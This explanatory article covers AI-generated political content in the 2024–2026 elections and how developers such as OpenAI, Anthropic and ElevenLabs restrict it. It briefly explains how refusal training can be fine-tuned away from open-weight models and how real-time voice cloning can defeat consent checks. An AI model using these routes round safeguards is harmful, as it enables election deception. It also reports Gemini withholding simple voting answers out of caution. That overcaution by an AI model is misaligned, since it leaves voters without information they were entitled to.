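# AI-generated political content in elections and developers' restrictions on making it

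## How AI-generated political content is made and where a developer can stop it

AI-generated political content is any text, image, audio or video about candidates, parties or voting made wholly or partly with generative AI, which is software that produces new media from a written instruction or a sample. Campaigns, their supporters, parody accounts and people running covert efforts to sway elections all make it. Much of it is not meant to fool voters, though some is. The companies that develop the tools set limits, called access restrictions, on what political users may do with them. They enforce these limits by contract, by refusing requests, by filtering or by closing accounts.

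### The kinds of content

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In October 2025, during Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account named RTÉ News AI posted a fake news bulletin in which a copy of a real newsreader presented the news and the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw. The video drew almost 30,000 views in about 12 hours before Meta removed it (The Irish Times, 2025, *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race*). It is a clear example of a deceptive deepfake, since it works only on viewers who believe it is real.

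Campaign ads are often less clear-cut. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (Reuters, 2026) describes one in which the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm showed a realistic likeness of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, reciting social media posts. He had written the posts years earlier but never performed them, and the ad carried the label "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. A Georgia Republican's campaign went further and made Senator Jon Ossoff appear to say that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram, a line the campaign made up.

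Openly artificial satire is not seriously meant to pass as a recording. Ken Paxton, running for the Senate in Texas, posted a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the people in the background have no faces and that a disclaimer appears at the end. But an ad can be both satire and a deepfake, because "satire" describes its purpose and "deepfake" how it looks. An attack ad on Representative Thomas Massie, covered in the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*, opened with a notice that it was satirical, then showed realistic footage of him dining and laughing with two Democratic congresswomen. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that people scrolling quickly often miss the clues that something is a parody.

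A good deal of AI imagery replaces stock footage of things like streets, factories and crowds, and doesn't falsely show a real person doing something. The Wesleyan Media Project, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), looks for such visuals separately from deepfakes when it tracks US political ads. The distinction can be unclear. One of Crockett's own ads ended with her among dozens of supporters, and Google's Gemini chatbot identified that image as made with Google's AI. Such detection tools make mistakes, and her campaign did not address whether it had used AI. If the crowd was synthetic, the image still implied something about how much support she had.

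A cloned voice is a synthetic copy of one person's speech. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, explains the two ways to make one. Text-to-speech software turns a typed script into speech in the chosen voice. Voice conversion makes a recording of one speaker sound like another, keeping the emotion and breathing of the original. Both use models trained to capture the features of speech from many speakers, so cloning a new voice now takes only a short sample. Kat Wall, a candidate for the Texas House, used cloned voices in a labeled parody that portrayed her opponent as a friend of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping.

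Synthetic text attracts less attention because nobody can see that it is synthetic. Campaigns can use it to produce many versions of the same appeal, one for each group of voters, at almost no cost. In 2023, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages for specific kinds of voters on request, against OpenAI's own rules (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). A persuasive chatbot can do more than a form letter because it can answer a voter's objections. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026), one Republican operative said that AI agents would soon be phoning voters to win them over.

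### The New Hampshire robocall

A case from January 2024 shows the whole process by which AI-generated political content is made and reaches voters. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but few incidents are as well documented, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, obtained the emails and texts of those involved. Most of this account comes from the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024).

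Shortly before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, political consultant Steve Kramer wanted a recording in President Joe Biden's voice that urged voters to stay home. The national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not on the ballot, but local supporters were asking voters to write in his name. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, though he later said the Phillips campaign knew nothing of the plan.

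At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans. At 10:13 Carpenter sent back two versions of the finished audio, which he had made on the website of ElevenLabs, a startup that sells synthetic speech. He later said the job took under 20 minutes and cost him $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. Carpenter also said he believed that Kramer worked for Biden and that the recording would save the candidate a trip to the studio, according to Vermont Public, in *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). If that is true, Carpenter did not know he was making a fraud.

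The message used "malarkey," a favorite word of Biden's, and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election," though voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer had a calling firm send it on Sunday evening to a list of likely Democratic voters. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run the write-in effort. Kramer chose a local number because people are more likely to answer one. By 7:12 p.m. the firm had placed 9,581 calls. Only the voice came from an AI developer, while the voter list, false number and dialing were ordinary methods for a political dirty trick.

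Tracing the voice took days. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, split the 39-second clip into 155 segments and compared them with the output of 122 text-to-speech systems. Its chief executive reported a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components (Balasubramaniyan (2024), *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*). ElevenLabs' own public detector gave the phone recording a 2% chance of being synthetic, and 84% after Pindrop cleaned the audio. ElevenLabs then traced the user and, after the primary was over, suspended the account, according to a person familiar with the matter (Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*).

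On February 8, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI voices. In September, it fined Kramer $6 million. It calculated the fine at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The fine was for the false caller ID, and the same law would have applied if a human impersonator had read the script. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls onto the network, settled for $1 million.

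A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of all 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that his lawyers argued that the unsanctioned primary was only a straw poll, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it and that the message never gave Biden's name. Kramer told the jury he had meant to warn the country about AI. He did not appear in a civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three individual voters, so in November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the robocall statute and two state laws. The judge barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide and awarded each of the three voters $7,500. Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. After nearly two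 years of legal action, the companies that handled the calls had settled, but Kramer had paid nothing.

### Where the developer could have acted

The usage policy comes first: the written rules a user accepts on signing up. In January 2024 ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians if listeners would clearly hear them as parody, and its chief executive said that it would remove impersonations made without permission. The robocall broke those rules, and the rules did nothing to stop it. Written terms deter users who have a reputation to lose, and they give the company grounds to act against the rest. ElevenLabs tightened its policy on impersonating public figures that February, GZERO Media noted in *Hello yes this is Scott’s AI voice speaking*. By that autumn it had banned political campaigning and the mimicry of candidates outright, as it explained in ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation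 for elections* (2024). (The next section covers the rules of the larger companies.)

An identity check ties an account to a person. ElevenLabs already required a credit card for voice cloning, which helps investigators afterwards but doesn't show what the customer intends. A stricter check requires proof of consent. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes the company's current version, in which the user reads a newly generated script aloud and the system compares that live voice with the uploaded sample. Carpenter could not have passed this check as Biden without a second tool to disguise his voice as he spoke. Such tools exist, and in a letter to ElevenLabs, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited researchers who found that people with limited technical skill can clone voices in real time.

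Safety training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of requests it should decline and rewards it for declining them. This makes the model likely to refuse such requests, but a reworded one may still get through. Developers rely heavily on this training for chatbots. A text-to-speech system has much less scope to refuse, because it is built to read out whatever script it receives.

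Filters are separate programs that scan either the request before the model runs or the output before the user gets it. By late 2024 ElevenLabs had a classifier for political content, which would easily have flagged Kramer's script because it mentions Democrats, Republicans and Donald Trump. Voter suppression is harder to detect because the script's line about saving your vote reads like ordinary campaign advice unless the filter can detect that it is false. A voice company's filter also has no access to the phone list or the spoofed caller ID.

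A likeness block stops a tool from depicting or voicing a particular real person. ElevenLabs compares each uploaded sample with a list of protected voices, which in 2024 covered hundreds of politicians and celebrities. This control most clearly suits the New Hampshire case, since a sitting president is an obvious person to put on such a list. It is weaker for candidates for lower offices because there are many more of them to cover. US state legislatures alone have more than 7,000 seats.

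The remaining controls act after the content is made. An account ban ends one customer's access, but existing files stay in circulation and the customer can try to return under another name. A provenance mark is a watermark hidden in the file, or signed metadata attached to it, that shows which tool made or altered the file. A mark prevents nothing by itself, but one that survived a phone line could have replaced days of forensic work with a quick check. Metadata does not survive a phone line, and Murphy and colleagues reported that its loss from the call recordings was one reason the analysis was so difficult.

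### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model, as it does when the model is hosted. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can log, filter or refuse any request. ElevenLabs' service and ChatGPT both work this way.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't see requests made to a downloaded copy, and there is no user account to close.

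| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Provider can watch for breaches | License still binds the user, but the developer cannot see breaches |
| Identity check | At sign-up or before cloning | At most once, at download; copies pass freely from user to user |
| Safety training | Present | Present at first; the user can train it away |
| Filters and likeness blocks | Run on every request | Run only if the user installs them and leaves them on |
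| Account ban | Possible | Nothing to ban |
| Provenance mark | Provider can add it to every output | User can usually delete the step that adds it |

Safety training is the only technical control that reliably stays with a model file when it is copied, because it is part of the parameters. But a user who has the parameters can change them, and a short round of further training on examples of compliance can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse. A developer can also leave material out of the original training data so that the model never becomes good at a task, but this is difficult for political text, which draws on the same skills as any other persuasive writing.

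The division is less strict in practice than it appears in the table. Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers, and that company can filter content and ban users like any other host. Restrictions are harder to enforce when someone runs a model on a private machine. This matters most for influence operations, the coordinated and usually covert campaigns covered in a later section.

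An attacker blocked by one company's hosted tool can switch to another that does the same job. This is called substitution, and it limits what any single developer's rules can achieve. Pindrop had 122 speech systems to compare, and Balasubramaniyan expected the next attacker to pick a different one. It is also unclear how much difference AI-generated content made. The FCC did not have to show that even one voter stayed home, because the caller-ID law requires only the intent to defraud. Looking back on the 2024 campaign, Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI had turned out "not to be necessary to mislead voters."

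So the questions are how much harm AI-generated political content does and how much of that harm developers' restrictions prevent.

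## What developers' rules say about candidates and campaigns

A usage policy is a company's promise about what it will allow, but it is only weak evidence of what its tools do. A later section covers tests of whether the tools refuse. Developers' policies differ in what they are meant to stop. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restricts mass-produced political persuasion even when it is true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, allows honest campaigning and restricts deception. The image generator Midjourney bans all campaign images, while xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has no clause on elections.

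The US midterms were held on November 3, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced new policies later that month, so the versions now on their websites did not apply to campaigns before the vote.

### OpenAI: a limit on scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force on election day, ban any use for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). Taken literally, that would bar a candidate from asking ChatGPT for help with a speech. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) points out that the company's public statements were more permissive.

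OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* resolves most of this conflict by defining "political campaigning" narrowly, as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging." OpenAI uses that term for mass-produced or automatically distributed content that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure, even by implication. The ban applies to everyone, from a supporter working alone to a Senate campaign.

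OpenAI allows campaigns to use its models mostly for office work: internal memos, event logistics, summaries of polls and public records, coding, cybersecurity, legal compliance and budgeting. Campaigns can also brainstorm slogans and get help with speeches, scripts and talking points, provided a person will deliver them. OpenAI forbids using its models to create or automatically distribute campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts and comments. Users may not have the model decide which voter should get which message, connect it to outside distribution tools or build a chatbot that talks to voters. One Republican operative told Axios that AI phone agents were coming, but these would break OpenAI's rules even if they disclosed that they were AI. OpenAI also forbids fake endorsements, testimonials and voter letters.

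Some requests are hard to classify under these rules, but drafting a speech is clearly allowed. Writing a phone-bank script is also allowed, even if volunteers read it to 10,000 voters, so "scaled" can't simply refer to audience size. OpenAI seems to care mostly about whether software takes over producing or sending the messages.

OpenAI clearly forbids using its tools to write 500 campaign emails, each tailored to its recipient. It rules out individualized or segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent." Without that clause, a campaign could have had a staff member approve each email and called the work human-directed. The rules are less clear about a single fundraising email sent to 50,000 people. OpenAI lists campaign emails among its forbidden examples, but it also permits "everyday writing" and gives no number at which writing becomes scaled. A staffer could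 reasonably believe that asking ChatGPT to tidy up one email is allowed.

It is even harder to tell whether the ban covers a single attack image. The ban applies to pictures as well as text, but OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates scaled content or automates its distribution, and a campaign making one image is not. However, the forbidden examples include "posts," with no minimum number. OpenAI's separate rule against using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" probably matters more in practice. A photorealistic picture of an opponent taking a bribe would break this rule, but an obvious cartoon of the same scene probably would not. An ad like the one of James Talarico reciting his old posts is less clear, because it depends on whether small type in a corner is enough to prevent confusion.

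OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI." This explains why the ban covers even honest content, since the worry is how quickly mass persuasion has become cheap, and that applies to true emails as well as false ones. But this reason supports a temporary limit, and OpenAI has given no date or condition for lifting it.

OpenAI began selling advertising in some of its products in 2026, but it refuses political ads "this cycle" (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). This restricts who can buy ad space in ChatGPT but doesn't affect what campaigns make with ChatGPT and publish elsewhere.

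On October 20, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI added a control that alters some images instead of refusing to make them. When a user asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, ChatGPT now returns a cartoon-style illustration instead of a photorealistic one. For example, a request for poll workers dumping ballots in a river should produce a drawing. OpenAI wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an invented scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. Its rules still prohibit using any image, including a cartoon, to interfere with an election.

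This is a sensible way to treat pictures whose harm depends on looking like photographs, but it is narrow. OpenAI describes the change as covering scenes of interference and discouragement, so a realistic picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation would still fall under the likeness rule.

The next version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20 and keeps the campaigning ban. It also lets OpenAI exempt partners from some of its restrictions case by case. The passage on exemptions gives national security work as its example and does not mention campaigns.

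### Anthropic: a limit on deception

Anthropic's earlier rule was stricter. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and from soliciting votes or donations, so even drafting a campaign speech was forbidden.

Anthropic dropped the blanket ban in a policy revision effective September 15, 2025. Users had complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, according to *Usage policy update* (2025). Anthropic said it still took the risks to democratic processes seriously, but would now prohibit only deceptive or disruptive uses and those that involved targeting voters. By April 2026, the company was testing whether Claude fulfilled legitimate election-related requests, including "creating campaign content", according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

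On election day, a campaign could use Claude to write a speech, a leaflet or an attack on an opponent's record, as long as the content was not misleading. It could not use Claude to invent a grassroots movement, spread false information about voting or deceive voters with synthetic media of politicians. Bernard noted in June that Anthropic offered no models that generate images, audio or video, so a campaign could not use Claude to generate the attack image.

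Anthropic's policy at the time of the midterms prohibited personalized campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data, so the 500 emails would have broken it if they were tailored using a voter file. Sending 500 copies of one honest email would probably have been acceptable. But Anthropic also prohibited automated messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin, and it is unclear whether an email signed by the campaign that doesn't mention AI would count as concealing its origin.

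The newest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Its section on democratic processes no longer includes the line on personalized targeting, which suggests that a campaign may now tailor honest messages to individual voters. The rules against fakery are more detailed than before. They cover undisclosed synthetic media, networks of websites falsely presented as independent of each other, and content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, election authority or news outlet. Writing the script for the fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly would plainly break these rules. Clearly disclosed parody is allowed.

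OpenAI and Anthropic restrict different things. An honest campaign that wants 500 tailored emails can now apparently get them from Claude, but OpenAI's rules prohibit using ChatGPT for this. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because counting messages is easier than judging whether a claim about a candidate is true. But it also prohibits a lot of ordinary political speech that Anthropic allows.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

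Google and Meta both publish political content and make tools that generate it, and many of their explicit rules are about publishing. Both require political advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content. Google's YouTube also requires ordinary creators to disclose AI content. These rules apply when someone posts a video, regardless of which tool made it.

Google has given less detail about what its own tools will make. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to its AI products in general. According to a summary in Search Engine Journal, the policy prohibits, among other things, impersonation without disclosure and misrepresenting where content came from. Google's head of trust and safety, Richardson (2026), wrote in September in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the company was introducing "additional protections to limit the creation of misleading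 election-related images." The statement did not describe these protections, so a campaign could not tell from it which images Google's Gemini would refuse to make.

Meta's election statement for 2026 covers labels on AI-made ads, covert influence campaigns and account security for public figures. Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot. As of June, Microsoft had not updated its election commitments from November 2023. They mostly promised services to others, such as a tool for campaigns to digitally sign their own images and a team to advise them on AI. Microsoft said little about what its own AI products would refuse. Either company may well have had unpublished controls, but campaigns would not have known what those controls required.

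xAI, since renamed SpaceXSI, is different again. Its policy at the midterms, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), contains no clause on elections or campaigning. That is not the same as having no relevant rules. Users may not deceptively impersonate a real person, fabricate endorsements, or depict someone in a defamatory way or "in a false light," a legal phrase for creating a misleading and offensive impression of a person. The Georgia ad in which Jon Ossoff seems to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram would arguably break the false-light rule. Mass emailing of honest appeals would not break any of these rules. Bernard also cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that the company's chatbot readily endorses candidates.

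### Midjourney and ElevenLabs: bans on campaigning

Two smaller companies ruled out political work entirely. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid making images for a political campaign or to try to influence an election. Only the image's purpose matters, so a volunteer who makes and posts a single honest, flattering picture of a candidate to win votes has broken the rule. Midjourney also warns that its automatic filter is not a guide to what it permits, so a user can break the rules even if the filter lets the image through.

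Before the 2024 election, the voice company ElevenLabs announced a similarly wide ban on campaigning, which it defined to include advocating for a candidate, issue or position, and asking for votes or money. It also banned mimicking politicians' voices and stated no exception for politicians who consent. Yet in the same announcement the company took pride in having helped lawmakers "reclaim their voices." Presumably it would let a legislator who had lost the ability to speak use a voice clone in office, but the campaigning ban would seem to stop them from using it to campaign. Bernard still listed ElevenLabs in June 2026 among the companies with rules specifically on elections.

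The developers' rules at the midterms apply to the same three requests roughly as follows. This comparison omits Meta AI and Microsoft because neither had set out election rules for its AI tools by June.

| Company | Draft of a speech | One attack image | 500 tailored emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | Unclear; forbidden if a realistic likeness could confuse viewers | Forbidden, even with human review |
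| Anthropic | Allowed | Claude does not make images | Forbidden if tailored from personal data |
| Google | No ban in its election statement | Unspecified protections if misleading | No ban in its election statement |
| xAI | No rule against it | Forbidden if deceptive, defamatory or in a false light | No rule against it if honest |
| Midjourney | Does not apply (images only) | Forbidden | Does not apply (images only) |
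| ElevenLabs (2024 rules) | Forbidden to voice it | Forbidden as campaigning | Forbidden to voice them |

If one company forbids a campaign's request, the campaign can usually find another company that allows it. The exception is realistic, deceptive content about a real person, which nearly every company with published rules prohibits in some form.

### Licenses for open-weight models

A developer that lets people download a model can still attach conditions to its use. Meta releases its Llama models under a license whose acceptable use policy prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation," as Bernard notes. That clause doesn't limit volume, so a campaign could generate five million honest emails with Llama without breaking it.

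Meta could in principle sue anyone who broke the license for breach of contract. But it would first have to learn of the breach, show that the text came from Llama and find out who made it. The license mostly affects companies and official campaigns, which have lawyers and can be sued.

Some other open-weight models have no such conditions because their developers use standard open-source licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, that allow use for any purpose. A user who objected to Llama's terms could choose one of these models instead.

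ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated in October 2026, also applies to copies of the company's models that customers run offline or on their own premises under a written agreement. ElevenLabs may not see what these customers generate, but it knows who they are.

### How the rules tightened, then loosened

OpenAI's focus on volume predates the 2024 campaign. Early versions of its rules explicitly prohibited fundraising emails. Kim Malfacini, who had helped write the rules, later told The New York Times that campaigns were free to use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow." After the newspaper contacted OpenAI, the company reworded its policy to prohibit generating "high volumes of campaign materials."

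A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quoted Malfacini and asked what "scaled" meant. It pointed out that most political fundraising emails come from firms that write for dozens of campaigns, and asked whether such a firm could use the tools. Under the current help page it may not, at least to write the emails.

In January 2024 OpenAI said people could not build applications for campaigning or lobbying, or chatbots that pretended to be candidates. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and X signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. The accord covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate's or election official's appearance, voice or actions, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The signatories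 promised to take precautions against people creating such content, attach provenance marks, try to detect it on their platforms and respond to it.

The accord was weaker than it sounds. Just Security (2024) observed that the companies promised "reasonable precautions" without defining "reasonable," which left each company to decide what to ban. The accord's definition also left out text, so it did not cover false articles about a candidate, even in large numbers. The commitments ran only through 2024. The accord did establish some common ground on deceptive deepfakes, but it did not require companies to restrict honest campaigning. OpenAI's limit on scale and Anthropic's blanket ban both went further than it required.

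Midjourney did not sign, but in March 2024 it began blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When Associated Press journalists asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach, they got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, and a second attempt set off an abuse alert. The company's chief executive, David Holz, told users that the block was temporary and that he didn't much care about political speech but also didn't want to spend all his time policing it, according to O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. Holz also expected people determined to make deepfakes to substitute other tools, which they could tune to a specific person and which would work better than his.

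OpenAI and Google also barred users from making images of public figures with their tools during 2024. Both relaxed this rule in 2025, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) documented. OpenAI did so first, when it launched a new image model in ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behavior, wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Public figures could fill out a form to opt out of appearing in ChatGPT's images.

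Jang's argument is strong for satire, since a ban on depicting politicians also stops people from mocking them. It is weaker for realistic fakes, which harm the person depicted and voters who believe the picture. An opt-out form is also much more useful to a senator with a legal team than to a school board candidate, who may never hear of it. OpenAI still prohibited confusing uses of a likeness, but once it let ChatGPT depict politicians, it had to rely more on users to obey that rule.

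OpenAI was stricter about video than about still images. It intended its Sora app to show people only if they had opted in by recording a "cameo" of themselves. It told Columbia Journalism Review that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. OpenAI therefore still used likeness blocks, but it judged the risk from still images low enough to do without a default ban.

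Google followed in October 2025 with an image release that let Gemini produce realistic pictures of Biden, Trump and Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, later confirmed that another Google image model, Nano Banana Pro, would also depict public figures. Meta AI and Grok were already the least restrictive of the tools the Review's researchers tried. By then, politicians' own use of AI had made the old bans look dated. Cuomo's campaign ad showed an AI version of him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia professor who used to work in content moderation, warned that openly artificial ads like this were "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways."

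Google similarly announced in December 2023 that its chatbot, now called Gemini, would answer only some kinds of election-related queries. The limits covered candidates, voting procedures and results, and Google told CNBC that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" (*Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*, 2024). In August 2024 it extended them to several other products, including the AI summaries in Search and Gemini's image generator (*Google Places Further Restrictions On GenAI Products Ahead Of 2024 Elections*, MediaPost, 2024). The limits mainly protected voters from wrong information given by a chatbot, but they also meant that someone who asked Gemini a simple question about how to vote might get no answer.

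Bernard found that by June 2026 Gemini was responding to election queries again, though the default search page still left out AI answers about elections. In September Google said it was adding polling locations, registration deadlines and live results to Gemini and to the AI features in Search. The data would come from state and local governments, the nonprofit Democracy Works and the Associated Press.

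## Counts of AI-generated content in real campaigns

Nobody has counted all the AI-generated content in any election, but researchers have counted it in paid ads in the United States, in American candidates' websites and posts, and in images that people shared online around a Canadian election. It made up about 2% to 8% of each. American campaigns rarely disclosed it, and their spending on ads that contain it grew very quickly in 2026. The counts give much weaker evidence of which tools people used, so they seldom show whether anyone broke a developer's rules.

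### Paid ads in the United States

The main count of AI political ads comes from political scientists at the Wesleyan Media Project. They collect AI ads that news media have reported, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and look for deepfakes and other AI visuals while coding ads for their regular research. They take spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that monitors political ads on broadcast television, streaming television and the internet.

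The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first tally in May and updated it twice before the election. The October figures cover ads in 34 states. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports them in more detail.

| Published | AI ads found | Spending on them | From Republican sponsors | From Democratic sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
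|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 18% of ads | 48% |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads | 11% of ads | 31% |
| October 15, 2026 (ads through October 11) | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads | 12% of ads | 27% |

For the whole 2024 election cycle, Wesleyan had found less than $50,000.

Some of the growth during 2026 comes from better searching. In May, Wesleyan's coders had just started checking ads for AI, so the first list relied heavily on news stories and disclaimers. By September they were adding ads they had found themselves. But most of the growth is probably real. Twenty of the 33 ads on the May list had first run since the start of April, and a more careful search is unlikely to explain the jump from $50,000 to $137 million.

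The change in searching matters more for disclosure. The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% to 27%. Researchers built the list partly by searching for disclaimers, which favors ads that have them, so the share would have fallen as coders added ads they had recognized by eye, even if campaigns had not changed their habits. The October figure is therefore the best of the three, though it may still be too high because unlabeled ads are harder to find. An ad without a disclaimer is not necessarily illegal. Two of the project's directors, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing labels to a patchwork of state laws.

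The $137 million is what sponsors paid to run the ads, and making the AI content would have cost a tiny fraction of that. Wesleyan counts all the spending on an ad, whether AI produced every frame or a single crowd scene. The AI ads that Wesleyan found account for about 2% of all political ad spending, which had passed $7 billion for the cycle by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

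The true share is higher, because the method works best on obvious fakes. Michael Franz said the project can catch ads like one from Maine's race for governor, which shows Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. But "we miss less obvious uses of AI," he said. The coders may well miss an AI-generated factory floor, and they have almost no chance of noticing that a chatbot wrote the script. The count also excludes posts that campaigns don't pay to promote.

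Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending. Their larger advertising budgets explain only a little of this. Republicans had about 58% of the two parties' spending in Senate races in the two weeks before October 11, based on totals in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, offered a different explanation in Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, saying that campaigns worry about how their own voters will react to a new technology and that Republican leaders have been outspoken in support of AI. Democrats may also use AI in less visible ways, mostly for scripts and background footage, in which case Wesleyan would miss more of their ads than of the Republicans'.

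### Who counted the $187 million?

A larger figure circulated after the election. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) described that total as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credited Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a journalism institute, but did not say who did the counting.

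The $187 million figure probably came from the Wesleyan Media Project. The project's 2024 figure was less than $50,000, and $187 million is about 3,700 times that. The amount is also consistent with the project's earlier counts. Its total rose by $57 million in the roughly five weeks before October 11, and another $50 million in the last three weeks of a campaign, when advertising is heaviest, would be unsurprising. But the attribution remains an inference, because the newest item on the project's list of releases on November 24 was dated October 30 and was about government ethics.

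The 90% figure is doubtful as a share of ads. Republicans had 81% of 220 ads in October. To reach 90% by election day, their side would have had to release about 200 new AI ads in three weeks while everyone else released none. But their share of spending was already 88% and could easily have reached 90%. Most likely, someone misreported a share of spending as a share of ads.

### The ads about James Talarico

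Counting AI ads gives each one equal weight, but the ads against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, differed greatly in how false they were.

*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that on March 11, 2026, Senate Republicans released a deepfake video of Talarico reciting his old posts. Talarico had written the posts, but a viewer who took the video for a recording would wrongly believe he had also said them on camera. Senate Republicans could have shown screenshots of the posts, but the deepfake added a voice and facial expression of their choosing and made remarks from years earlier look recent.

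This ad is easy to find with Wesleyan's method because it is a deepfake, it has a label, and the press covered it. It is harder to say whether the ad was "disclosed", since the small label in the corner would presumably count as a disclaimer even if many viewers never noticed it.

In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six AI ads mocking Talarico over several days. By June 22 they had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times, counting repeat showings to the same person. One shows him rolling out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border fence while tattooed men with guns cheer. Talarico had said that the border should have a giant welcome mat, but he had added "and a lock on the door." Another shows him in a dress, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing the gender of "all your offspring." That misstates his position, since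 he had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, released an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender that Paxton's campaign made up, according to Rogelberg.

A list of AI ads can include accurate quotations, selective quotations and pure invention. Counting the deceptive ones requires checking each ad against what the candidate said, which takes far longer than recognizing a synthetic face. AI ads can also repeat distortions that people were already using. Paxton and other critics had often quoted the remark about the welcome mat without the part about the lock before the AI ad illustrated the same distortion.

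### What candidates publish themselves

Most candidates never buy a television ad. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) gives a broader picture by using material from candidates' own websites, emails and X accounts. Its list of 12,977 candidates is limited to the top two finishers in general elections for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found campaign websites for 8,171 of the candidates and X accounts for 4,246.

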